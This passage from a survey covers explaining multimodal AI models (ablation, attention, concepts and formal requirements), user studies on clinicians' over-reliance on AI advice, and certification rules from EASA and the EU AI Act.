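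Removing an input can also mislead in ways that no substitute input fixes. Suppose a model correctly judges that a photograph of a dog does not match a caption about a cat. Without the photograph, it will probably still answer "no match". A tester who measures only accuracy would conclude that the photograph was irrelevant, although the model had to compare it with the caption. Parcalabescu and Frank avoid part of this problem by hiding many combinations of image patches and words and recording how the model's score changes.

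Developers can repeat a measurement with several substitutes and trust only the conclusions that hold for all of them. For the tumour model, the conclusion that most of the prediction came from separate effects holds with every substitute, but a precise figure of 3% does not.

### The dispute over attention maps

Many developers avoid removal and instead display attention weights, which a model already calculates to set how much each word or patch contributes to a weighted sum. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed research published between January 2020 and early 2024 on explaining attention-based models. It found that explanations were most commonly based on attention, but that these often missed interactions between modalities. One reason is that information also passes through connections that bypass the attention layers.

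A large attention weight also does not always have a large effect. A patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01 adds 0.009 to the sum, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 2 adds 0.2, about 22 times as much. Either contribution may have little effect on the output after later layers process it. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word lowered the score.

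Agarwal concludes that attention shows where a model sends information, not what caused its answer, and cites experiments on language models in which researchers changed the attention weights without changing the output. Parcalabescu and Frank also reject attention as a basis for measuring how much each kind of data contributes to the output, but they describe whether attention reflects importance as debated. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention is not an explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that this depends on what one expects an explanation to do.

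Swift and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between attention weights and interaction in their tumour model, which is good evidence against using attention to measure interaction. The weights can still help a developer choose which regions to test by removal, because they are part of the model's computation and take almost no effort to display.

### Concepts shared between image and text

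An explanation would ideally use one concept for both inputs, such as "fluid in the lung", and show whether it came from the X-ray, the note or both. Sparse autoencoders could in principle find such concepts, but Agarwal sees no good way to apply them. A separate autoencoder for each modality gives two unconnected lists of concepts, and a single autoencoder for the combined inputs quickly becomes too large to train.

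*GeoPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step by looking for directions shared by images and text in the activations of 22 vision-language models. It finds the 64 main directions for images and the 64 for text, and counts directions as shared if the angle between them is less than about 45 degrees. It also finds directions specific to images. Shared directions generally became more common in the early layers, but this did not show whether a model used the image effectively. On questions that required looking closely at the image, correct answers had stronger image-specific components than wrong ones.

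They then strengthened the image-specific directions while the models were running, which raised accuracy by a relative average of 7.63%, so a model with 60% accuracy would improve to about 64.6%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the directions affect answers. But nobody has named the directions, and a shared direction could represent a common topic such as "hospital" as easily as a clinical finding. To support the name "fluid in the lung", a tester would have to add or remove the finding in the X-ray and in the note separately, and check that the same direction responds to both changes.

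### Three requirements for an explanation

Agarwal proposes three requirements for any explanation of a model that takes several kinds of input, whether the explanation uses heatmaps, concepts or something else. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for input $x$, $E_m(x)$ the explanation for modality $m$, and $x_{-m}$ the input $x$ with modality $m$ replaced by a neutral substitute.

The first requirement, modality influence, compares how much the output and the explanation change when the tester removes a modality:

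$$\lVert E_m(x) - E_m(x_{-m}) \rVert \;\ge\; \alpha_m\, |f(x) - f(x_{-m})| - \beta_m ,$$

with constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \ge 0$. If the diagnosis changes greatly without the X-ray, the explanation for the X-ray has to change too. (The paper's summary describes the effect on the other modality's explanation, which is a different test.)

As written, the formula would not detect the pneumonia shortcut. Removing an X-ray that the model ignores leaves the output unchanged, so the right side is zero or negative and any heatmap passes. Agarwal writes that the explanation should then hardly change, but enforcing this would also require an upper limit on that change. The constants also have to be fixed in advance, because a large enough $\beta_m$ lets every explanation of a bounded output pass.

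The second requirement, synergistic faithfulness, has two parts. The tester keeps only the highlighted parts of one modality, then removes only those parts, and leaves the other modalities complete each time:

$$|f(x) - f(x_m^{\text{keep}})| \le \epsilon_m^{\text{keep}}, \qquad |f(x) - f(x_m^{\text{remove}})| \ge \epsilon_m^{\text{remove}} .$$

The parts an explanation highlights should be enough to preserve the output, and removing them should change it. This test works for the joint pneumonia model, but not for the model that needs only either the X-ray or the note. Removing the hazy areas from the X-ray would not change that model's output, because the note is sufficient, so even a correct explanation would fail the test. Testers would also have to remove the highlighted parts of both inputs together.

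The third requirement, unified stability, limits how much explanations may change after small changes to the input. For a change in modality $m$ from $x_m$ to $x'_m$ that preserves its meaning, and for a tiny change $\eta_m$ and any other modality $n$, the limits are

$$\lVert E_m(\ldots, x_m, \ldots) - E_m(\ldots, x'_m, \ldots) \rVert \le L'_m \lVert x_m - x'_m \rVert ,$$

$$\lVert E_n(\ldots, x_m + \eta_m, \ldots) - E_n(x) \rVert \le L_{n,m} \lVert \eta_m \rVert .$$

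If $L_{n,m}$ is 2 and the X-ray changes by 0.01, the explanation for the note may change by at most 0.02. Agarwal illustrates a violation of this limit with a photograph of a white dog beside a bicycle. After a slight change to the image, the model wrote the same caption, but the concept "memes" now scored higher than "puppy" and "labrador". However, stability does not prove faithfulness, since an explanation that was the same for every input would be perfectly stable.

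Neither Agarwal nor the studies of MM-SHAP, InterSHAP and MultiSHAP test any method against all three requirements. Kibria and colleagues found that researchers mostly evaluate explanations of multi-modal models unsystematically. Agarwal suggests using artificial tasks in which the true contribution of each modality is known. Wenderoth and colleagues use artificial data of this kind, but only to test whether a percentage is right, not whether a heatmap, a highlighted word or a concept is.

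## What people do with these explanations

Even a faithful explanation helps an operator only if it leads to better decisions. Suppose a hospital adds named features and marked regions to its melanoma classifier. The dermatologists may like the new display, understand the classifier better, diagnose more accurately, or accept more of its mistakes. Any of these can happen without the others. Some of the experiments described so far measured understanding. They tested, for example, whether CW-Net's display helped people predict a car's behaviour, or whether Park and colleagues' sentences revealed a model's answer. Accepting the classifier's mistakes, called over-reliance, matters most for safety.

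### What doctors like

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 people, 15% of them medical students and the rest physicians, to rate eight ways of explaining an AI diagnosis. The examples were chest X-rays with a heatmap, a box around the suspected disease, a written report, a chatbot conversation, or one of the four pairings of picture and text. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 included:

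| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Fast | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The box with a report scored highest on every question, while the heatmap scored lower than no explanation on most of them. Participants also saw one correct and one false diagnosis for each type of explanation, but across all types, about half of them trusted the false ones. Even with the box and report, 32% of judgements were false and another 20% partly false.

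The sample is small, and with only two diagnoses per type, one difficult X-ray could account for a difference between types. The researchers also assembled some examples by hand, for instance by adding a report to an image that already had a box. The ratings are decent evidence of what doctors want to see. The error figures are a reason for caution, but they aren't enough to rank the explanations by safety.

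### Good explanations of wrong advice

An earlier and larger experiment found a similar gap between how much people liked explanations and how useful the explanations were. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggested finding alone, or with a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The same classifier made all the suggestions, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right on 70% of them.

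Participants liked the written explanations best and the heatmaps least. They estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to the participants' average accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, they were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone.

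Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. This differs from both faithfulness and whether the diagnosis is right. For example, a sentence might correctly describe a hazy area in the lung while the AI attributes it to the wrong disease. With text of this kind, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than without an explanation. When good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice, text and a heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation.

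If developers make the explanations more medically accurate without improving the diagnoses, the wrong diagnoses may become more convincing.

The opposite mismatch, a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation, is also common. *ReCAP* (2026) examines methods that select a few concepts one after another to reach a diagnosis. On average over five datasets, 27% of correct diagnoses from the strongest earlier method rested on at least one wrongly detected concept. *ReCAP*'s method reduced this to 9.6%. A careful doctor who notices the wrong concept may reject a correct diagnosis.

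### Named features for dermatologists

In the 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with explanations that named and outlined features in the image as well. Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised their balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanations raised it to 73.2%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The explanations did raise the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%.

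The clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the AI's wrong diagnoses before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards. This increase was not statistically significant either, but its 95% confidence interval was −1.2 to 10.9 points. The study is therefore compatible with both no harm and a considerable rise in over-reliance.

It also shows that clinicians often disagree on the reasons for a diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features that two clinicians chose for the same image overlapped by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.27 for a clinician and the AI. A dermatologist who sees an unexpected feature on the display therefore can't conclude that the AI is wrong, because a colleague's choices would often differ just as much.

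Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why their 2025 follow-up did find a significant gain. The new display showed only the explanation the AI was most confident about, the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence, and the AI was more accurate. All three changed at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The dermatologists also saw each image first without the explanation and then again with it, and a second look may help by itself. The researchers consider this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

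The follow-up also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. When the AI explained its output, their gaze stopped at an average of 16.7 points per image if they agreed with it and 22.7 if they disagreed. Disagreement seems to prompt a closer look, which is reassuring for cases in which only the AI is mistaken, but doesn't help when the doctor makes the same mistake and so agrees with it.

### Letting people correct the concepts

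Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether people make better decisions when they can correct the concepts in a bottleneck. They recruited 705 members of the UK public online. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat".

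Each model used six concepts. Each person judged ten items, and the researchers selected them so that the model was right about eight. One group worked without help. The others saw the model's answer, the answer with the detected concepts, or the same display with the option of switching any concept on or off, which updated the answer immediately. The participants' accuracy was:

| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
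|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The figures marked "about" follow from the other averages and could be off by four or five points.

In both experiments, people with access to the concepts did better than people without any help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. The model alone was right 80% of the time. The best teams were 3 points ahead of it, but the planned statistical tests compared only groups of people, so they did not test this lead. Even a small lead would be better than the average result in an analysis of 106 experiments, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which found that people and AI together did worse on average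 than the better of the two alone.

People mostly used the corrections as intended. In the bird experiment, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. They identified 88% of the birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. In the email experiment, corrections made no difference to accuracy, perhaps because it is harder to judge whether an email conveys "time pressure" than whether a bird has a striped chest.

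More than a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer. But this compares the more active members of one group with everybody in the other. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. This reply is weak because even active users had less to gain from the vaguer email concepts.

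The last column of the table matters most for safety. People without help seem to have done best on the birds that the model got wrong, though none of the differences in that column was significant. With emails, the concepts helped people resist the model's errors, and accuracy was 68%, against 55% for the answer alone. But the bird results show how a display can raise average accuracy while people catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

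Experts have tried correcting a model's concepts in only a small study. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology used a model with 22 concepts. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to the concepts, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Across this study and a larger one in which lay people played blackjack, the concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's without significantly improving accuracy. Every doctor could correct the concepts, so there was no comparison group for measuring the effect of the corrections.

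### How many concepts a person can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people online to mark which concepts from a list appeared in a photograph and then predict which of four classes a model had chosen. The display calculated a score for each class from the marked concepts.

| Concepts listed | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
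| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |

People who saw example images of each class instead of concepts predicted 60.0% correctly and took only 11.6 seconds. When asked how long an explanation should be, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using no more than 32 concepts.

That limit mainly reflects what people said they preferred. They could not use that many concepts reliably, and overlooked more than a quarter of them even in a list of eight. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats eight as the best number for accuracy and reports that most of its explanations contain eight concepts or fewer. Short lists are sensible, but the accuracy figures hardly support eight over 32, because the difference of about one point is tiny compared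 with the variation between participants.

The task was also harder than reading a finished explanation, because people had to check every concept themselves. A dermatologist who knows the features well might manage a longer list, but a driver with a second or two could not check even eight concepts. However, shortening the list can make the explanation incomplete, for example if it names five concepts when the model's answer depended on thirty.

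### Agreement and citations as persuasion

When a model uses several kinds of data, a developer could show users a separate assessment based on each. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people who judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the overall advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers selected the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

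Agreement therefore carried no information about whether the advice was right, but people who saw it followed the advice more often. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions. In many real systems, agreement probably makes an answer more likely to be right, so it is reasonable to consider it. The worry is that people treated agreement as proof and made no use of disagreement. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), however, cites a finding that people question an AI more when its written and visual explanations conflict.

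Citations can persuade doctors in a similar way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To find out how the physicians used the advice, the researchers calculated two rates:

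$$\text{adoption} = P(\text{switch to the AI's answer} \mid \text{physician wrong, AI right}),$$

$$\text{resistance} = P(\text{keep own answer} \mid \text{physician right, AI wrong}).$$

Ideally both would be 100%. Adoption was 64.3% and resistance was 64.6%, but both depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the sources | Adoption | Resistance |
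|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 76.9% | 34.8% |
| None supports the answer | 34.0% | 92.0% |

When CORA's wrong answer appeared to have support, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. However, they judged the sources after reading CORA's answer, and those already inclined to accept the answer may have judged its sources more generously. To establish that the citations caused the change, researchers would have to vary them at random.

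### Why the results conflict

One reason is simply how often the AI is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which its advice is right, $a$ the person's accuracy in those cases, and $r$ their accuracy in the rest. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = p\,a + (1-p)\,r .$$

In the bird experiment, adding concepts to the model's answer raised $a$ from 0.85 to 0.90 and lowered $r$ from about 0.55 to about 0.50. With $p = 0.8$, overall accuracy rises from 0.79 to 0.82. With $p = 0.5$, as in Wagner and Schlippe's survey, it would stay at 0.70. The same explanation could therefore appear to help in one study but not in another, even if people reacted to it the same way in both.

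The benefit of an explanation also depends on the task. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people find the decision difficult and the concepts easy to recognise. With medical images, the decision is often difficult, but so is recognising the concepts, given how little clinicians agree on the features of a mole. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in visual reasoning tasks, most of the gain came from the AI's answer, and there were no significant differences between the kinds of additional support.

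The findings on expertise look contradictory. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians who used skin microscopy more regularly gained slightly more from explanations. The follow-up found no link between years of experience and how much clinicians gained. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most and experts did not gain significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites skin-diagnosis experiments in which lay people over-relied more on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

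Some of these results are compatible because beginners have more to gain from correct advice but are less able to recognise bad advice, so whether the AI helps them overall depends on how often it is wrong. Medical training alone is not enough to protect against bad advice, though. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

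The effect of time pressure is a larger gap in the evidence. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, people took 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and a heatmap, but the researchers did not vary how much time people had. In a busy clinic, doctors might skip the explanation or glance at it and feel reassured, and these two reactions would affect safety differently.

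Finally, the studies differ in whether people judge the case before they see the advice. The physicians who used CORA had to commit to an answer first, while the participants in the X-ray experiment saw the AI's suggestion along with the image. Committing first gives doctors an opinion to compare with the advice. It may also reduce over-reliance, but the CORA study did not compare the two orders. Some support comes from research on "cognitive forcing", which means designing a display so that people have to think before they accept advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort.

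### What a trial would have to measure

"Helps the operator" can count as a safety claim only after a trial has separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. The trial needs to randomly assign operators to work alone, see only the answer, or see both the answer and the explanation. If the 2024 melanoma study had compared only its first and last phases, the explanations would have appeared to add 7 points, when about 6 of those came from the AI's diagnosis. A fourth group could receive explanations that belong to other cases. If this group trusted the AI as much as the group with the correct explanations, the content of the explanations apparently would not matter to them.

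The participants should be the people who will use the system, working at their normal pace. The cases should include many of the AI's real mistakes, with both good and poor explanations, because Kayser and colleagues found that the two had opposite effects. The trial will therefore contain far more errors than everyday practice. The researchers can correct for this by measuring $a$ and $r$ separately and calculating $A$ with the error rate they expect in use.

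The trial should report more than average accuracy. For a melanoma classifier, it should report missed melanomas separately from false alarms, because a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. It should also report adoption and resistance, which requires each doctor to answer before seeing the advice. If doctors will see the advice immediately in practice, the trial also needs a group that does so, because answering first may change how they use the advice. The trial should also compare the team with the AI alone, because the team may be less accurate.

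The researchers also have to decide in advance how much additional over-reliance would be acceptable. If the limit is 2 points, the whole confidence interval for the increase must lie below 2. The increase in the 2024 melanoma study was "not significant", but the study would still fail this test because its interval reached 10.9.

Meeting such a limit takes a lot of data. If operators resist about 65% of wrong advice, a confidence interval of plus or minus 2 percentage points for the difference between two groups requires about 4,400 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group. The CORA study measured its resistance rate on 48 decisions. Researchers could reduce the number of decisions needed by testing each doctor with both displays in random order, or by accepting a wider limit for less dangerous errors.

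A single session also cannot show what happens once operators are used to the display. After months of mostly correct advice, they may stop reading the explanations or learn which ones to distrust. A trial would have to follow them long enough to find out, and a major change to the model or display could make its results out of date.

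## What certification rules and certifiers ask of explanations

A manufacturer that ran such a trial would know whether its explanations help operators, but not whether an authority would accept them as evidence. Fresz and colleagues put this question to experts in 2024. The experts expected explanations to help with certification, but not to determine the outcome. European regulators have since set out their expectations in more detail, but it is still unclear how to establish that an explanation is correct.

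### Fifteen interviews in early 2024

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people between January and March 2024. All came from or lived permanently in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers found them through their own networks. The interviews therefore show what arguments experts make, but not how common each opinion is among certifiers.

All 15 interviewees considered explainability important, but they had been chosen for their work on it. Most had not yet made it part of normal development, partly because the benefit seemed too small to justify using it. Developers tended to pick methods that were easy to use. They often chose SHAP, a feature-attribution method based on Shapley values, although the interviewees knew the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability.

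In their own projects, explanations exposed errors in an image application and bias in a text application. Other projects failed because users found the explanations too complex, or because the methods could not detect frequency patterns in time series.

Experts' opinions on the role of explanations in certification fell into two main groups. Some expected the role to be minor. They pointed to other measures, such as minimum performance scores, and doubted that explanations of complex systems could ever be robust or complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds defects belongs in it. They saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property) and the judgement of human inspectors.

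Neither group would certify a system based on its explanations alone, but they disagree about whether incomplete evidence should count at all. The study's summary lists the expected impact as "medium" for eight experts, "low" for three, between the two for three, and "medium/high" for one. The most optimistic was an explainability researcher who trusted certain methods because of their theoretical guarantees.

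Almost all the experts agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. The standard for the lathe can set a maximum probability of dangerous failure per hour, but nobody could name an equivalent number for "sufficiently explained". The experts repeatedly asked for clear requirements of this kind, because without them companies can't tell whether they comply.

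The experts had some hope that newer approaches might show how a model works in general, including concept-based methods, neuro-symbolic methods, and mechanistic methods that trace a network's actual computations. The study also lists multi-modal explanations as promising, and the experts expected language models to handle several kinds of data. Some interviewees already used concept-based explanations, but the study describes no project that used them as evidence for a certificate. For certification, the experts expected more from formal verification, estimates of a model's uncertainty, and other AI systems that examine the model.

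### Evidence that nobody checks

According to two of the certification experts, certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. They assume that it matches the product. A better type of explanation would not solve this problem.

This assumption is fairly safe for the lathe, because an engineer can compare the circuit diagram with the machine. It is much less safe for a melanoma classifier whose manufacturer submits TCAV scores to show that rulers do not raise the melanoma score. TCAV scores can reverse from one layer to the next, so a manufacturer who tested only one layer could submit an honest but misleading file.

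Dishonest manufacturers could go further and manipulate established methods to produce almost any explanation. Fresz and colleagues conclude that someone has to take responsibility for the explanation's correctness. Manufacturers could guarantee it, which they can hardly do with current methods, or certifiers could examine how the explanation was produced, which would require considerable expertise in AI.

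Another interviewee, with a background in neuroscience, doubted that a correct explanation is possible. People often act on intuition and justify themselves afterwards, and the interviewee saw AI explanations as the same kind of justification. On this view, only the complete calculation from input to output would explain the result, and nobody could follow it. Fresz and colleagues reply that an ideal explanation could summarise the calculation correctly, for example through concepts. That is reasonable in principle, but an assessor would still need evidence that a particular summary is correct.

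Since early 2024, concept-based methods have developed quickly, and a planner with a concept layer has run in a real car. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and aviation regulators have proposed rules. There is still no agreed measure, and *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) still finds no universally applicable definition of an explainable system.

### Nineteen objectives for aviation

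The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA intended it as a basis for later rules. It covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team. It distinguishes two kinds of explainability by who needs the explanation.

Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want detailed insight into how the system works. Its nine objectives are:

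| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each of these groups needs explained |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions the system was designed for |
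| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it |

Only the first three concern explanations in the sense of heatmaps or concepts. The other six would help an investigator reconstruct what happened even if nobody could explain the network's reasoning. In the CW-Net cyclist test, for example, a recording of the planner's inputs would have shown that they contained no information about cyclists.

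Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and others who use the system at work:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Describe the need for explanation for each relevant output |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Give users what they need to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Match the amount of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system |
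| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the amount of detail, where the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 | Decide when the explanation appears, given how urgent the situation is |
| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation or further details on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| EXP-18 | Train users to respond to warnings about operating conditions or low confidence |
| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act |

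EASA advises that an AI system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. EASA also recognises that a long explanation can overload the user and a very short one can leave them understanding too little.

The explanations required depend on what the AI does. If it only augments a person's existing work, for example by highlighting nearby aircraft, ordinary rules for cockpit displays are enough. Operational explanations become necessary when the AI helps someone make a decision, such as choosing an airport for a diversion. A fully autonomous system without an end user would not need operational explanations, but developers and investigators would still need explanations of it.

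Issue 02 lists some explanation methods under EXP-03. Methods for explaining a whole model include visualising filters and finding the inputs that activate them most. Methods for explaining single outputs include heatmaps and simple local approximations of the model. EASA says the list is illustrative and applies mainly to networks that process images. None of the 19 objectives mentions concept-based or multi-modal explanations or rules them out.

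Concept-based explanations would suit EXP-12 well. EASA suggests telling users which elements of the situation the system selected and analysed, as the description "approaching stopped vehicle" does. The named methods, however, include heatmaps and most-activating inputs, which can both mislead.

Objective EXP-17 addresses faithfulness most directly, but it is also the least developed. EASA describes in detail how applicants might make explanations relevant, timely and suitably detailed. For validity, it gives only the one-sentence objective and does not suggest how to meet it. An applicant could therefore follow all the advice on presentation and still have no accepted way to show that an explanation is true.

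EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability. Learning assurance covers the quality of the data, the training process and the testing of the model. EASA does not treat explanations as a substitute for this or other evidence. It also acknowledges that current technology may not yet meet some of the objectives.

### From guidance to aviation rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The AI Act applies to aviation through aviation law, so the proposal responds to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In comments to the trade press, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA called operational explainability a key element that helps operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely.

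The proposal also initially limits how safety-critical an AI system's function may be, and it does not allow systems to keep learning while in use. The restriction on learning makes explanations more useful as evidence, because a finding about a network may no longer hold after further training.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public would have three months to comment, but the consultation closed in March 2026. EASA had still not responded to the comments in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will then apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

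EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the existing software standard, DO-178C, is not enough because it requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and back again, while no requirement specifies a network's weights. The paper also argues that DO-178C assumes the same input always gives the same output. This objection is weaker, because a network that has stopped learning can meet that condition.

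In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) comes closer to addressing unchecked evidence. It suggests that authorities ask what they can review themselves and what may need independent assessment. It also proposes that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such checks, EASA proposes that the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

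This rule would make sense for explanation methods, many of which now use AI to name concepts. A developer who uses SemanticLens to find suspicious neurons does not have to trust the tool if they confirm each finding by experiment. But an applicant who cites the absence of suspicious neurons as evidence of safety is relying on the tool, and would need evidence that it can be trusted.

### What the AI Act requires

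The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as robot-assisted surgery, software that sorts job applications, and credit scoring. It also says that if nobody can find out why an AI system made a decision, it is hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly, which is one reason to want explanations.

Three articles matter most for explanations:

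- **Article 13** requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe what the system can do to help explain its output.
- **Article 14** requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.
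- **Article 86** gives some affected people a right to an explanation. If a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of the three requires a particular type of explanation. The words "where applicable" in Article 13 seem to allow a system with no explanation function, provided that users can interpret its output in another way. According to Leue and colleagues, Walke and colleagues found the Act too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability. Article 14 is more concrete where it refers to over-reliance, which researchers can measure in a trial.

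Article 86 is meant to help the person affected by a decision, rather than to provide evidence for an authority. If a bank uses an AI system to refuse a loan, for example, a counterfactual explanation could tell the applicant what change would have led to another result, such as "with €200 more income per month, you would have received the loan". This helps the applicant contest the decision or apply again, and it can be true even if it reveals almost nothing else about the model.

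An authority needs to know whether the model treats whole groups unfairly or fails under certain conditions. Correct explanations for a thousand applicants would not establish this if the serious errors occurred in other cases. Test results for 100,000 applications could satisfy an authority even if an applicant could not learn from them why the bank refused the loan.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, except critical infrastructure. The list does not include ordinary medical diagnosis, so a patient with a misdiagnosed mole could not rely on this article to demand an explanation of the classifier's output.

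An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. These standards are meant to translate the Act's general requirements into technical ones, and a provider that follows them can presume its system meets the requirements they cover.

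In November 2026, the standards were still in development. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked to make this work more transparent. Two experts whom Fresz and colleagues had interviewed considered explainability more a social than a technical question, and therefore a poor fit for technical committees. One added that committee members may lack time to follow the research, so a standard could be out of date when it appears.

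### Cars, common terms and medical devices

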